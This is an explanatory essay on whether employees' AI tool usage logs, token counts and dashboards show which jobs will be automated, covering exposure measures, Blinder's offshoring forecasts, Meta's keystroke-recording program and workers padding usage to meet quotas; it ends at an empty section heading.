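# Whether workers' use of AI tools shows which jobs will be automated

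## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Many employers can now see which of their workers use AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, how much they use them and sometimes what for. The companies that sell the tools have much larger records, and since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have released data or studies that link use of their products to kinds of work. Economists use these records as evidence about which jobs machines will take over. How good that evidence is depends on several steps of reasoning that people often treat as one.

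Suppose a support clerk and an accountant at the same company use the same AI tool all day, and their employer sees similar usage totals for both. One manager might conclude that both jobs will disappear, and another that these are the two best-equipped people in the company, because the totals are consistent with either conclusion.

Those totals usually come in tokens, the units of text in which AI companies count and bill use. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that 100 tokens make about 75 words of English. If the clerk pastes in a 300-word complaint and gets back a 150-word reply, that is roughly 600 tokens. Some models also generate hidden "reasoning" before they answer, and OpenAI bills for that too, so a short reply can cost far more than its length suggests. A token count therefore measures how much text went through the model, but not which piece of work the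 text belonged to or whether the reply was useful.

Getting from totals to jobs requires a description of what each worker does. Economists usually treat an occupation, meaning a type of job, as a bundle of tasks, a practice that *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) traces to work by Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003. A task is one piece of work within the job, such as answering a billing query. The usual list of tasks is O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which has detailed data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. O*NET lists thirteen tasks for customer service representatives, including resolving billing complaints, keeping records of each contact and referring unresolved grievances to another department. Those for accountants and auditors include reconciling accounts that don't match, conferring with company officials on regulatory matters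 and advising clients on long-range tax plans. The share of the week each task takes also matters, because a tool that handles refunds changes a clerk's job much more if refunds take three days a week than if they take an hour.

### Three links between heavy use and fewer jobs

"They use AI for everything, so that job will be automated" contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

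1. Heavy use of AI on a task shows that AI can do the task (the capability link).
2. The employer then gets the task done without a worker (the task-automation link).
3. The occupation then employs fewer people (the displacement link).

Any of these can hold while the next one fails.

Suppose the clerk's tool writes good answers to billing queries, and the clerk uses it for nearly all of them. That use is decent evidence that the tool can do the task, but it is weaker than it looks, because forty prompts about one refund may mean that the tool keeps getting the refund wrong. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched Claude conversations to O*NET tasks for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They concede that their data "cannot reveal how Claude's outputs are actually used in practice", so such data would not show whether the clerk sent the draft, rewrote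 it or threw it away.

Even if the tool can answer billing queries, the company may still want a clerk to read each answer before it goes out, because a wrong refund or a rude reply could lose it money or customers. The company may also run billing software that the tool can't access. The accountant may have to keep a task because the law requires it, or because a client wants a named person to be responsible for the figures. In all of these cases, the tool is capable of the task but a worker still does it.

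Or the company does let software answer the routine queries, with no clerk involved. Even then, employment may not fall. The clerks may spend the freed hours on grievances that used to wait a week, or support may become so cheap that the company offers it on weekends and to customers who never had it. Economists use the term labor-demand response for how many people an employer wants once a task gets cheaper, and Yin and Ogut point out that it can't be recovered from conversation logs. They conclude that nobody should read observed use as displacement. The logs come from workers who still have their jobs and use the tool, and a worker who loses a job drops out of them.

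### What AI could do, and what workers do with it

Researchers measured the capability link before they had any usage data. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, assessed whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task on the O*NET lists, either alone or with extra software built on top. Large language models are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The share of an occupation's tasks that pass such a test is its theoretical exposure. If nine of the clerk's thirteen tasks passed, and every task counted equally, the occupation's theoretical exposure would be about 70 percent.

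Eloundou and colleagues define exposure to include both technology that helps a worker and technology that replaces one, so that number is not a 70 percent chance of losing the job. A high score for accountants is as consistent with faster accountants as with fewer of them. They also warn that their analysis assumes jobs break down cleanly into tasks. Task lists leave out some skills, and some tasks can't start until another is finished. They write that their analysis would largely fail if the breakdown misdescribes how people work.

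Observed exposure, the counterpart to theoretical exposure, uses usage data to measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI is seen doing, with some kinds of use counted more heavily than others. The term comes from Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory in March 2026. Anthropic sells the product whose use it is measuring, which matters when interpreting its figures. Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they had never seen Claude do it, so the task adds to theoretical exposure but not, so far, to observed exposure.

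Automated use counts more heavily than augmentative use. In automated use, a worker or a program hands the AI a whole task and gives little further input. For example, a clerk pastes in a complaint, copies out the reply and sends it. In augmentative use, the worker and the AI do the task together, with the worker guiding, checking or learning. For example, an accountant asks why two ledgers disagree, tests the AI's explanation against the bank statement, finds that it is wrong and asks again. The same person may use AI in both ways within an hour.

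Automated use is often confused with task automation. A clerk who pastes a complaint into an AI tool and sends its reply is still reading the complaint, choosing to use the tool and drawing a salary. Task automation, in the sense of the task-automation link, begins when the employer routes billing complaints to software and no clerk handles them. Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because of automation. According to O*NET, the United States had 2,814,000 customer service representatives in 2024. A fall in that number would be displacement if the cause were software answering the queries, but not if it were a recession or companies moving their call centers abroad. Much of the difficulty is in telling these causes apart.

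Some requests to AI models are sent by software, without a worker typing them. A company can connect its own software to a model through an application programming interface, or API, and the requests the software sends are called API traffic. For example, a help desk program might pass each incoming email to the model and post the answer on the customer's account. API traffic looks closer to task automation than messages typed into a chat window do, though a clerk may still approve every answer.

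An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own toward a goal. An agent told to reconcile the month's bank statement might match the entries, draft the adjusting ones and list whatever it could not explain. Every step uses tokens, so one instruction from the accountant can use more than a day of the clerk's chatting. This is another reason to be careful with the two similar accounts that the employer started from.

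### Why attention moved from forecasts to usage

For a long time, researchers could study future automation only by judging what machines could do. They used expert ratings, the text of patents, scores on AI benchmarks and, later, rubrics like the one in *GPTs are GPTs*. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that a theoretical score describes the AI of a particular moment and quickly loses its validity as models improve. A capability rating also doesn't show whether anyone has adopted the technology.

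Conversation logs seemed to solve both problems. They cover millions of real exchanges, can be sorted by task and can be updated every few months. Handa and colleagues offered theirs as a source of "leading indicators" of economic effects. Yin and Ogut criticize how economists use the logs, but still call them an important advance because they move measurement away from hypothetical capability. The case for keeping both measures is that logs show what workers are doing with AI, while capability measures show what they could be doing. In an industry where organizations adopt AI slowly, logs can badly understate what it is able to do.

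The other reason for the move is that capability forecasts have an awkward history. The best-known example is about offshoring rather than AI. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder rated 817 occupations by how easily someone in another country could do the work. He mainly considered whether a job had to be done at a particular place in the United States and whether it needed face-to-face contact. Computer programmers and data entry keyers scored 100 and billing clerks 90, while farmers and judges were rated impossible to move. He estimated that between 22 and 29 percent of American jobs were or would become "potentially offshorable" within a decade or two. The estimate did not rest on his judgment alone. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, used a household survey to measure offshorability in several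 ways and got roughly 25 percent each time.

Blinder wrote that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move offshore, and that nobody should treat his scores as probabilities. Much of the alarmed public commentary left out these caveats.

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared Blinder's scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. According to his counts, reported by the New York Times and reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of the 26 occupations in Blinder's highest-risk tier had added jobs and 11 had cut them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next tier down had gained more than 1.5 million. Data entry shrank, but the number of actuaries grew. The share of people working at home rose most in the occupations that Blinder had scored as easiest to send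 abroad. In a 2019 remark reprinted by the magazine Governing, Blinder said he had "missed the boat" in expecting the wage gap to push the work to India "rather than to South Dakota".

Of the three links, Blinder was right about capability, since the work could leave the office and a lot of it did. The forecast that others drew from his scores failed at the next link, because employers who could have hired abroad mostly did something else. The spread of home working is the closest parallel here to today's AI usage data. Anyone tracking it in 2015 would have seen the new technology taking hold in the same occupations that were thought to be at risk, but would have been wrong to infer that those jobs were moving abroad.

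This is only one case, and it has limitations. Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a marketplace for remote freelancers that stood to benefit from a favorable account of remote work. His data end well before Blinder's two decades were up. Sending a task to a lower-paid worker also differs from giving it to software, whose price can fall much further.

Ozimek's comparison of occupations with high and low scores is similar to, but simpler than, difference-in-differences, the method economists now use for AI. They measure how an outcome such as the unemployment rate changed in an exposed group, say programmers, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and subtract the change over the same period in an unexposed group, say cooks. If unemployment rose from 3 to 4 percent among programmers and from 5 to 5.5 percent among cooks, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. The estimate depends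 on the assumption that nothing else affected the two groups differently. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists factors that might have, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

One view is that heavy AI use by clerks or accountants means employers are about to automate their work, so usage logs give early evidence of which occupations will lose jobs. The other view is that AI mainly changes how people do their jobs, so heavy users are more likely to keep their jobs and work differently than to lose them.

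## Why AI usage might show an employer which work to automate

Workers' use of AI might give early warning of automation because it can help an employer find out which work to automate. The employer could ask people what they do all day or pay consultants to watch them, but somebody would still have to guess whether software could do the work well enough. Staff who already use AI have tested much of this without being asked. They have tried the tool on real work and kept using it where it helped.

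If the support clerk puts 40 billing complaints a week through the tool, her manager could learn from the log that the model can probably handle billing complaints, since people tend to stop using a tool that doesn't help. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97 percent of the tasks they had seen people do with Claude were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. This is a loose check, because the same ratings put exposure at 94 percent for computing occupations and 90 percent for office work, so most tasks in those fields would have counted as feasible whether or not people used Claude for them.

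The log also shows how often each kind of complaint arrives, which few managers know offhand. Frequency matters because automating a task takes roughly the same effort whether it comes up ten times or ten thousand. OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026) advises companies to start with a process that repeats often enough to learn from.

The price of running the model also varies a lot by task. When Anthropic matched work conversations from 2026 to occupations, those on marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those on editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. Pharmacists, however, earn nearly three times what statistical assistants do, but conversations on their tasks used about a twentieth of the tokens. On cost alone, employers would have the most reason to automate work like this, where pay is high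 and token use is low, but other obstacles can keep people from using AI for tasks it could do. Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude authorize drug refills, and they list legal constraints, specific software requirements and human verification among the reasons for such gaps.

Fourth, the log shows how much the worker corrects the output, which is the evidence the argument depends on most. If the clerk pastes in a complaint and takes the first answer, she seems to be adding little, but if she needs eleven messages, she is doing part of the task herself. An employer could rank its tasks by the number of corrections and automate those with the fewest first.

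That ranking would depend heavily on which product people used. Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat app and in Cowork, its product for longer tasks. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session for similar requests contained a single human prompt. An employer would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether blog posts need a person, depending on whether it had only the chat logs or only the Claude Code logs.

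When a worker doesn't correct an AI's answer, the reason may be that the worker knew exactly what to ask for. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject better. An employer that then removes the worker also loses that knowledge.

The reply is that the company now has the clerk's instructions on file. To get good answers, the clerk may have typed out that refunds under 50 dollars go through at once and that a second complaint within a month goes to a supervisor. A new clerk would once have learned these rules over several weeks, and now the company can paste them into an agent. OpenAI, which sells such an agent, gives the example of Basis, a startup that builds AI agents for accounting firms. Basis demonstrated its first-day onboarding process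 once and turned it into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for an agent, and onboarding went from two hours to 30 minutes. HR staff still handle the exceptions and update the skill. The example shows that an agent can follow a procedure once someone has spelled it out. Because Basis used a demonstration, it remains unclear whether old prompts would spell out a procedure well enough.

### Who makes the argument

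Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, make the most careful case that AI usage might show which work to automate. They think that the features of usage that raise an occupation's observed exposure score, such as automated use and API traffic, are "predictive of job impacts", and they hope the score could identify vulnerable jobs before any displacement is visible. Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo, also chose Claude usage over theoretical exposure for their study of pay and employment, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026).

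A narrower version of the claim applies only to tasks that move from the chat window to the API. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was making this move and that the move "may signal more imminent transformation of work" in the jobs concerned. Customer service tasks such as billing support were already common in API traffic. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the shares of sales outreach (such as researching leads and drafting cold emails) and automated trading each at least doubled.

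The automated share of AI use has not been a consistent indicator, though. In 2025 Anthropic found that 77 percent of business use through its API was automated, against about half of use on Claude.ai, and took this to suggest that "major labor market implications could be on the horizon". By February 2026 the automated share of API traffic had fallen sharply, even though coding tasks kept moving to the API. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) also overstated the earlier figure, reporting that three-quarters of companies delegated full tasks to Claude. Anthropic had measured the share of uses, and a company can delegate one task while its staff work through ten others with the AI.

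Executives and consultants usually present the argument as advice about redesigning roles. In *The Companies That Win With AI Won't Just Cut Costs*, Solis paraphrases Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as telling leaders to track where AI is automating work in near real time, redesign roles around it and retrain people. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) urges leaders to identify the employees with the strongest AI habits, make their workflows visible and turn what works into repeatable practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both profit when customers build more on their models. Neither piece of advice recommends dismissing heavy users, but once a company has made someone's method visible and repeatable, it depends less on that person.

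Workers have noticed that their use of AI might show an employer which work to automate. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes staff on edge after Meta began recording their clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews, and found both hope and concern. One remark, "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job", made the headline of Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, relays a warning from Anthropic that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

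In a 2026 survey that Anthropic linked to the usage of about 9,700 respondents, people who delegated work in a larger share of their AI sessions expected AI to do more of their tasks within a year. But they were also more likely to expect it to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. If heavy use foretold automation and workers could tell, the heaviest delegators should have been the most worried, yet they were the most hopeful. This is weak evidence either way, because enthusiasts may delegate more, as Anthropic concedes, and about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing. Respondents were much more pessimistic about others than about themselves. Only 10 percent thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance above 60 percent.

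### Whether employers do this

It is hard to find an employer that publicly says it uses staff usage logs to choose what to automate. The clearest descriptions of the method come from companies selling it. Unify offers a software agent that monitors workplace chat for recurring requests, groups similar prompts and, after three matches, proposes a workflow for an administrator to approve. Worklytics' *See What Your Team Is Actually Automating* advertises reports on which tasks each team already hands to AI. The reports use usage metadata, never the prompts themselves, so they could show an employer which tasks to examine but not how the work is done. Zapier's *AI Workflow Index* presents heavy adopters' habits as a guide to where to use AI and what to build next.

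Maynard's *Prompts Are Refactoring Targets* comes closest to a working example, but it covers only one person, who logs his own prompts to find which parts of his work to automate. Larger organizations seem to collect ideas more conventionally. A 2025 OpenAI guide, for example, covers gathering use cases across a business and ranking them by impact. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, treats top-down automation and bottom-up experimentation as separate ways of adapting. If usage guided automation, the two would be connected, with managers automating whatever uses the experiments had settled on.

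Some employers may already use their staff's AI logs to decide which work to automate without saying so publicly. They would have good reason to keep quiet, since staff who expected this would probably use the tools less, or differently. But for now this remains a possibility, and there is no public track record of how well it works.

### What the worker's checking costs

Suppose a clerk who costs a company $40 an hour takes 30 minutes to handle a billing complaint, so each complaint costs $20. If an AI model drafts the answer for $2 of tokens and she spends 10 minutes checking it, which costs $6.67, the total falls to $8.67. The company saves $11.33 per complaint but still needs her for every one, so the saving alone doesn't show that it could automate the work without her.

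Tokens are less than a quarter of the new cost, and even if the model were free, the saving would rise only to 13.33 dollars. Most of the remaining cost is checking, which a token count leaves out. The count would be the same whether the clerk spent one minute checking each answer or 27 minutes, and at 27 minutes the company would save nothing.

To do without the clerk, the company would have to eliminate her 10-minute check, which makes sense only if checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose her check catches every mistake, and a mistake that reaches a customer costs the company 200 dollars. Skipping the check saves 6.67 dollars a complaint, so it pays if fewer than one answer in 30 is wrong. If a mistake costs 5,000 dollars, skipping the check pays only if fewer than one answer in 750 is wrong, though the AI usage logs could be identical in both cases.

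However, the employer can need far fewer hours even if some checking remains. If the clerk checks one answer in ten, she spends an average of one minute per complaint, and one clerk can do the work that used to take thirty. The company must then accept the mistakes in the nine answers she doesn't read.

How often the task is repeated also matters. If a system reliable enough to run without her costs 3,000 dollars to build and saves 6.67 dollars per complaint, it pays for itself after 450 complaints. At 40 complaints a week, that takes about 11 weeks. For a task that comes up once a month, it would take more than 37 years.

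Anthropic's experience suggests that checking agents' work becomes the main constraint as AI use grows. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees turned to building tools to monitor the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Few companies resemble Anthropic, but people are still a bottleneck there even though it is about as advanced in using AI as any company.

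People's checking of AI output will probably decline last on the hardest work. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people bring to it, and that the value of its work depends on the user's ability to evaluate it.

### How much heavy use changes the odds

Suppose the employer can nevertheless cut out the checking on some of its work, and looks at heavy AI use to identify which work. Say a company divides its work into 100 task groups and will automate 20 of them over the next few years, though nobody yet knows which. Heavy AI use occurs in 16 of those 20 groups (80 percent) and in 32 of the other 80 (40 percent). The company will therefore automate 16 of the 48 groups with heavy use.

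Without usage data, a manager could only say that any given group had a 20 percent chance of being automated. Heavy use raises that estimate to 33 percent. Light use lowers it to about 8 percent, because only 4 of the 52 lightly used groups are among the 20 to be automated. Usage is therefore useful information, but a manager who predicted that every heavily used group would be automated would be wrong about two thirds of them.

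The result depends mostly on how common heavy use is in the work that the company does not automate:

| Heavy use among the 80 groups the company keeps | All groups with heavy use | Chance that the company automates a heavily used group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 80% |
| 10% | 24 | 67% |
| 40% | 48 | 33% |
| 80% | 80 | 20% |

In every row, heavy use catches the same 16 of the 20 groups. A list of automated tasks whose workers had all been heavy AI users would therefore look the same in the first row, where heavy use is an excellent signal, and in the last, where it gives the manager no information. Such a list would not prove that heavy use predicts automation. Blinder's offshoring scores were close to the last row over their first decade, when they bore no relation to job growth.

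Usage logs can't show how much of the work that employers won't soon automate involves heavy AI use, because that depends on what employers do later. There is some reason to think the share isn't small. By February 2026, Anthropic had seen Claude used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs. That count includes light use, so it doesn't measure the share directly, but use this widespread must include plenty of work that no employer is about to automate. As AI spreads, heavy use will become common in more of that work, which will make it a weaker sign of coming automation unless employers also automate faster.

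An employer can do better by counting fewer tasks, for example only those that recur, need few corrections and already run through company software. This would produce fewer false alarms, though it might miss more of the 20. Massenkoff and McCrory's score moves in this direction by giving automated use full weight and augmentative use half. But they chose the half weight by judging what ought to matter, rather than estimating it from tasks that employers went on to automate.

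### What has to be true for the argument to work

Each of the three links from heavy use to fewer jobs needs its own condition:

1. For the capability link, people must be using the tool heavily because its answers are good enough to use, and the answers must stay that good when a program or a less expert person gives the instructions. Logs are real evidence for the first half. To find out about the second, the employer has to try it.
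2. For the task-automation link, unchecked mistakes must cost less than checking, and the task must recur often enough to repay the cost of automating it. There must also be no law, software barrier or customer demand that keeps a person involved. The log has the number of repeats, but the employer has to get the rest from elsewhere.
3. For the displacement link, the hours saved must outnumber the hours for which the employer finds another use. In the example, a complaint takes the clerk 10 minutes instead of 30, so the company would need three times as many complaints to keep her equally busy with them. Her usage log has no information about whether they will come, or about what other work could fill her week.

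## What employers record about AI use, and how workers alter the record

The clerk's usage log is good evidence about her work only if she uses the tool as she would without a log. She probably knows that her employer can see the log, and she may use the tool differently depending on whether she expects her use to lead to promotion or redundancy. Employers also keep very different kinds of records, and workers can distort some much more easily than others.

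### From logins to keystrokes

The least detailed record is a list of who has a licence for an AI tool and who has logged in. Accenture, the consulting firm, tracked staff logins and made promotion depend on "regular adoption" of AI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Gizmodo's *The Token Belt-Tightening Is Coming for PDFs*. A login shows that someone opened the tool, but not what tasks they used it for. A person who opens the chat window every morning and closes it again looks the same in the record as a colleague who drafts every client report in it.

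Many companies now count the tokens each worker uses. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Is Being Measured in Tokens, but the Metric Falls Short* attributes the metric's appeal to its detail, since token counts arrive in real time and track each worker's activity. At Meta, an engineer used company data to build a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250 users. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to a report by The Information cited in Gergely's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. That averages about 700 million tokens per employee.

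A startup founder quoted in *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use*, a New York Times column reprinted in The Star, estimates that an AI agent left running full time uses about 700 million tokens in a week, about as many as the average Meta employee used in a month. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Meta's heaviest user used roughly 280 billion tokens, about 400 times the average. Gaps that large probably reflect how many agents people leave running more than how much of their job AI can do. Token counts also don't identify which tasks the AI was used for.

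Team dashboards add some context. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes analytics that show cost, by group and by user, next to output such as files edited. One customer quoted in it, a product director, says that "token usage alone doesn't tell you much" and that the better sign of value is which skills people run repeatedly. OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (2026) describes a similar console that also has "task insights" on what teams use AI for. OpenAI produces these only in aggregate and leaves them off by default for customers that keep their data in the EU. In *Anthropic запустила систему моніторінга витрат на ШІ для різних компаній*, Сизов (2026) reported that Anthropic added reports in October 2026 on what a team worked on, what it made, what that cost and where its workflows broke down.

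A dashboard like these could show a support manager that the team spends heavily on billing answers, but not how much of each complaint the clerks still handle themselves, because the AI tool doesn't record work done outside it.

Prompt text is the first record that identifies tasks directly, if somebody reads it. At Meta, staff could read one another's prompts, and engineers told Gergely that anyone who did could see that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company whose internal AI assistant logged the full text and time of every query. They had a language model sort the queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and off-task, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. The company held the same text, but headquarters did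 not look at it before deciding to change the company's AI policy.

Prompts still don't show what workers did with the answer, a limitation that Handa and colleagues acknowledged in Anthropic's own data. Recordings of screens and keystrokes would show the clerk pasting the draft into the customer's account, correcting the refund and pressing send, along with the work she did without AI. In 2026 Meta began making such recordings for a different purpose.

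### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would install software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites, and to take occasional screenshots. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to train AI agents in things they still did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. According to Computing's *‘Very dystopian’: Meta to track employee keystrokes to train AI systems*, a memo told employees that they could help improve the models "simply by doing their daily work".

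Meta promised to use the data only to train models and not in performance reviews, and said it had safeguards for sensitive content. These assurances did not address what many staff feared most, that the resulting agents would replace them. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had described a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" while people direct and review them, and Meta confirmed large layoffs the same week.

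When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth said there was no way to do so on a work laptop. Platformer reported that the tool could also observe staff in Gmail, and that he advised anyone worried to avoid checking personal email at work. Meta did not run the program in Europe because of privacy law. The Yale law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told reporters that the United States has no federal limit on worker surveillance, though some states require employers to disclose it.

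By early June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program, and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). The petition later passed 1,800 signatures. Then a Meta engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta's pause of the program was public by June 22, when *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) was published. Meta calls this a suspension and has indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). It has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

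None of this helps much in predicting which jobs Meta will automate. Skill with dropdown menus is useful in almost any office job, so the program is better evidence of what agents will be able to do in general than of whose work Meta would give them.

### What the records are for

Few workplace records of AI use are kept to train agents, the stated purpose of Meta's initiative. Microsoft set up an internal token dashboard in January to encourage people to experiment with language models, and Amazon and Meta had leaderboards that rewarded heavy use. Newer tools mostly deal with cost. Anthropic's tools alert administrators when an organization reaches 75 and 90 percent of its spending limit, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT to businesses with its own tracking and limits.

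Some employers also use the figures to evaluate workers. The Star reports that managers at Meta and Shopify began to count AI use in performance reviews, although Shopify says token use is only one of its measures. TechSpot reports that Duolingo had tried something similar and stopped.

Employers rarely say they record AI use to choose which work to automate, though OpenAI tells administrators to use its task insights to look for workflows that repeat across teams.

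The same records can serve all of these purposes, and workers have to guess which ones their employer has in mind. A long-serving Meta engineer suspected that even the leaderboard's real purpose was to generate training data, though nobody had said so. A clerk will want the log to look full if she believes it is for encouraging adoption, but empty, or at least uninteresting, if she believes it is for choosing whom to replace.

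### Tokenmaxxing

The first of these reactions is known in the technology industry as tokenmaxxing, which means using as many tokens as possible in order to look productive or keen on AI. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking the AI questions that the documentation already answers, having it prototype features that nobody intends to build, and using an agent for jobs that would go faster by hand. The engineer was fairly new and did this for job security, to avoid appearing to use too little AI. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed the minimum that developers were expected to spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on the coding tool Cursor. Developers there looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

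Gong and colleagues measured how common the practice is, which stories like these don't show. The medical-device company opened its AI assistant to all non-production staff in March 2025, and only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The company then required each of about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a fine of about 2 percent of monthly pay for people who repeatedly fell short. By the end of June, 59 percent had used the tool at least once.

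Some of this use appears to have been padding to meet the monthly quota. In 12 percent of the monthly records with any use, the employee had submitted exactly 200 queries, and in 95 percent no more than 220. Activity was flat for the first half of each month and then climbed, until each of the last working days accounted for 7 or 8 percent of the month's queries. Of all queries, 31 percent either exactly repeated one the same person had already submitted or had nothing to do with work. The true share of padding may be higher, since this figure leaves out new, vaguely work-related questions submitted only to fill the quota. A few of the repeats may also have been real attempts to get a better answer, although repeats clustered near the deadline.

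Clustering around a quota may harm predictions of automation more than junk queries do. If a saleswoman and a laboratory engineer both submit 200 queries because 200 is the quota, comparing their totals can't show whose work is better suited to AI.

The company later halved the target to 100, and headquarters' confusing announcement of the change gave the researchers something close to an experiment. Some branches switched in July, others later, and 15 kept enforcing the old rule through December. Comparing branches that had switched with those that had not, Gong and colleagues estimate that the lower target cut use by about 29 queries per person a month. Around 90 percent of the lost queries were repeated or off-task, and the small drop in useful ones was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Monthly sales by sales staff rose by about 7 percent, though this result is less certain because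 it comes from eight branches. The whole study covers a single company with a chat tool, but it is strong evidence that a lot of recorded use can disappear with little loss of real work.

Such padding may not be common across the economy. Huang and colleagues, who spoke to more than 50 business customers, think that the press overstated tokenmaxxing and that it came from bad incentives at companies such as Meta and Uber. They cite data from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, in which the median company spent $136 per employee a year on AI while those at the 99th percentile spent nearly $90,000. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue to investors, so it has an interest in the spending being real. Still, their account fits the other evidence. Padding appears where someone has set a target or published a ranking, so employers that have done neither probably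 have more accurate logs.

### Budgets and caps

Meta took its leaderboard down within about two days of the press reporting on it. The 30 days of tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, although Gergely assumes that Meta pays much less. Other companies were spending more on AI than they had planned. Uber had urged its staff to use AI as much as possible, spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. By mid-June AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also restricting use, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026).

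Spending caps have the opposite effect on the record. Huang and colleagues describe a large American aerospace and defense manufacturer that gave each employee an AI budget of $250 a month, which some heavy users spent in four days. At companies with Microsoft's office subscription, staff work out their ideas in the standard Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count against the budget, and only then spend metered tokens on Claude or Codex. The metered log therefore covers only the end of the task. A travel-technology company changed the default model for all its staff from Anthropic's Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, which can lower spending even if the work stays the same.

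A chart of AI use at Uber through 2026 would show a steep climb and then a limit. Company policy caused both, so neither would be a sign that the engineers' work had become easier or harder to automate. The caps also reflect opinions about what people should do themselves. Management at the aerospace company worried that bigger budgets would lead staff to automate things they shouldn't, such as writing emails.

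One large American airline avoids some of this by setting a token budget for each project based on the revenue it expects the project to bring in, much as it would budget for travel or contractors. This ties the tokens to specific work, though a project is much larger than a task.

### Accenture and the PDFs

Accenture's experience shows that total AI use can be misleading. After the company tied promotion to AI use, its staff used AI heavily. In leaked audio described in 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, Justice Kwak, who leads Accenture's strategy for AI agents, told an internal meeting that "it's actually not our engineers that are driving the token consumption". Much of it came from people in non-technical roles, on tasks such as turning PDFs into presentation slides.

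The content of the requests suggests that the consultants' higher token totals have more to do with file format than with the difficulty or value of the work, so they may not show that consultants' jobs will be automated before programmers' jobs. PDFs use many tokens because a model may have to interpret the layout, images and charts on every page as well as the words. A consultant who converts one long report could easily use more tokens than a colleague who asks whether a client should close a factory, though the colleague's question is much closer to what the client pays for.

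The requests still show that staff often need documents in another format and are happy to hand that chore over. Accenture could give them a cheap converter and save most of the tokens, but this would automate only a few minutes of formatting in a consultant's week.

Even that reading assumes that people wanted the slides. Staff who needed to show regular AI use had a reason to choose whatever tasks were easiest to give it, and Kwak's remark isn't enough to tell slides people needed from slides made to raise usage. He was also speaking only of "some of the data internally". Huang and colleagues found that the heaviest spending at other companies was mostly in engineering and data science, so Accenture's pattern may not be typical.

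### Hiding AI use

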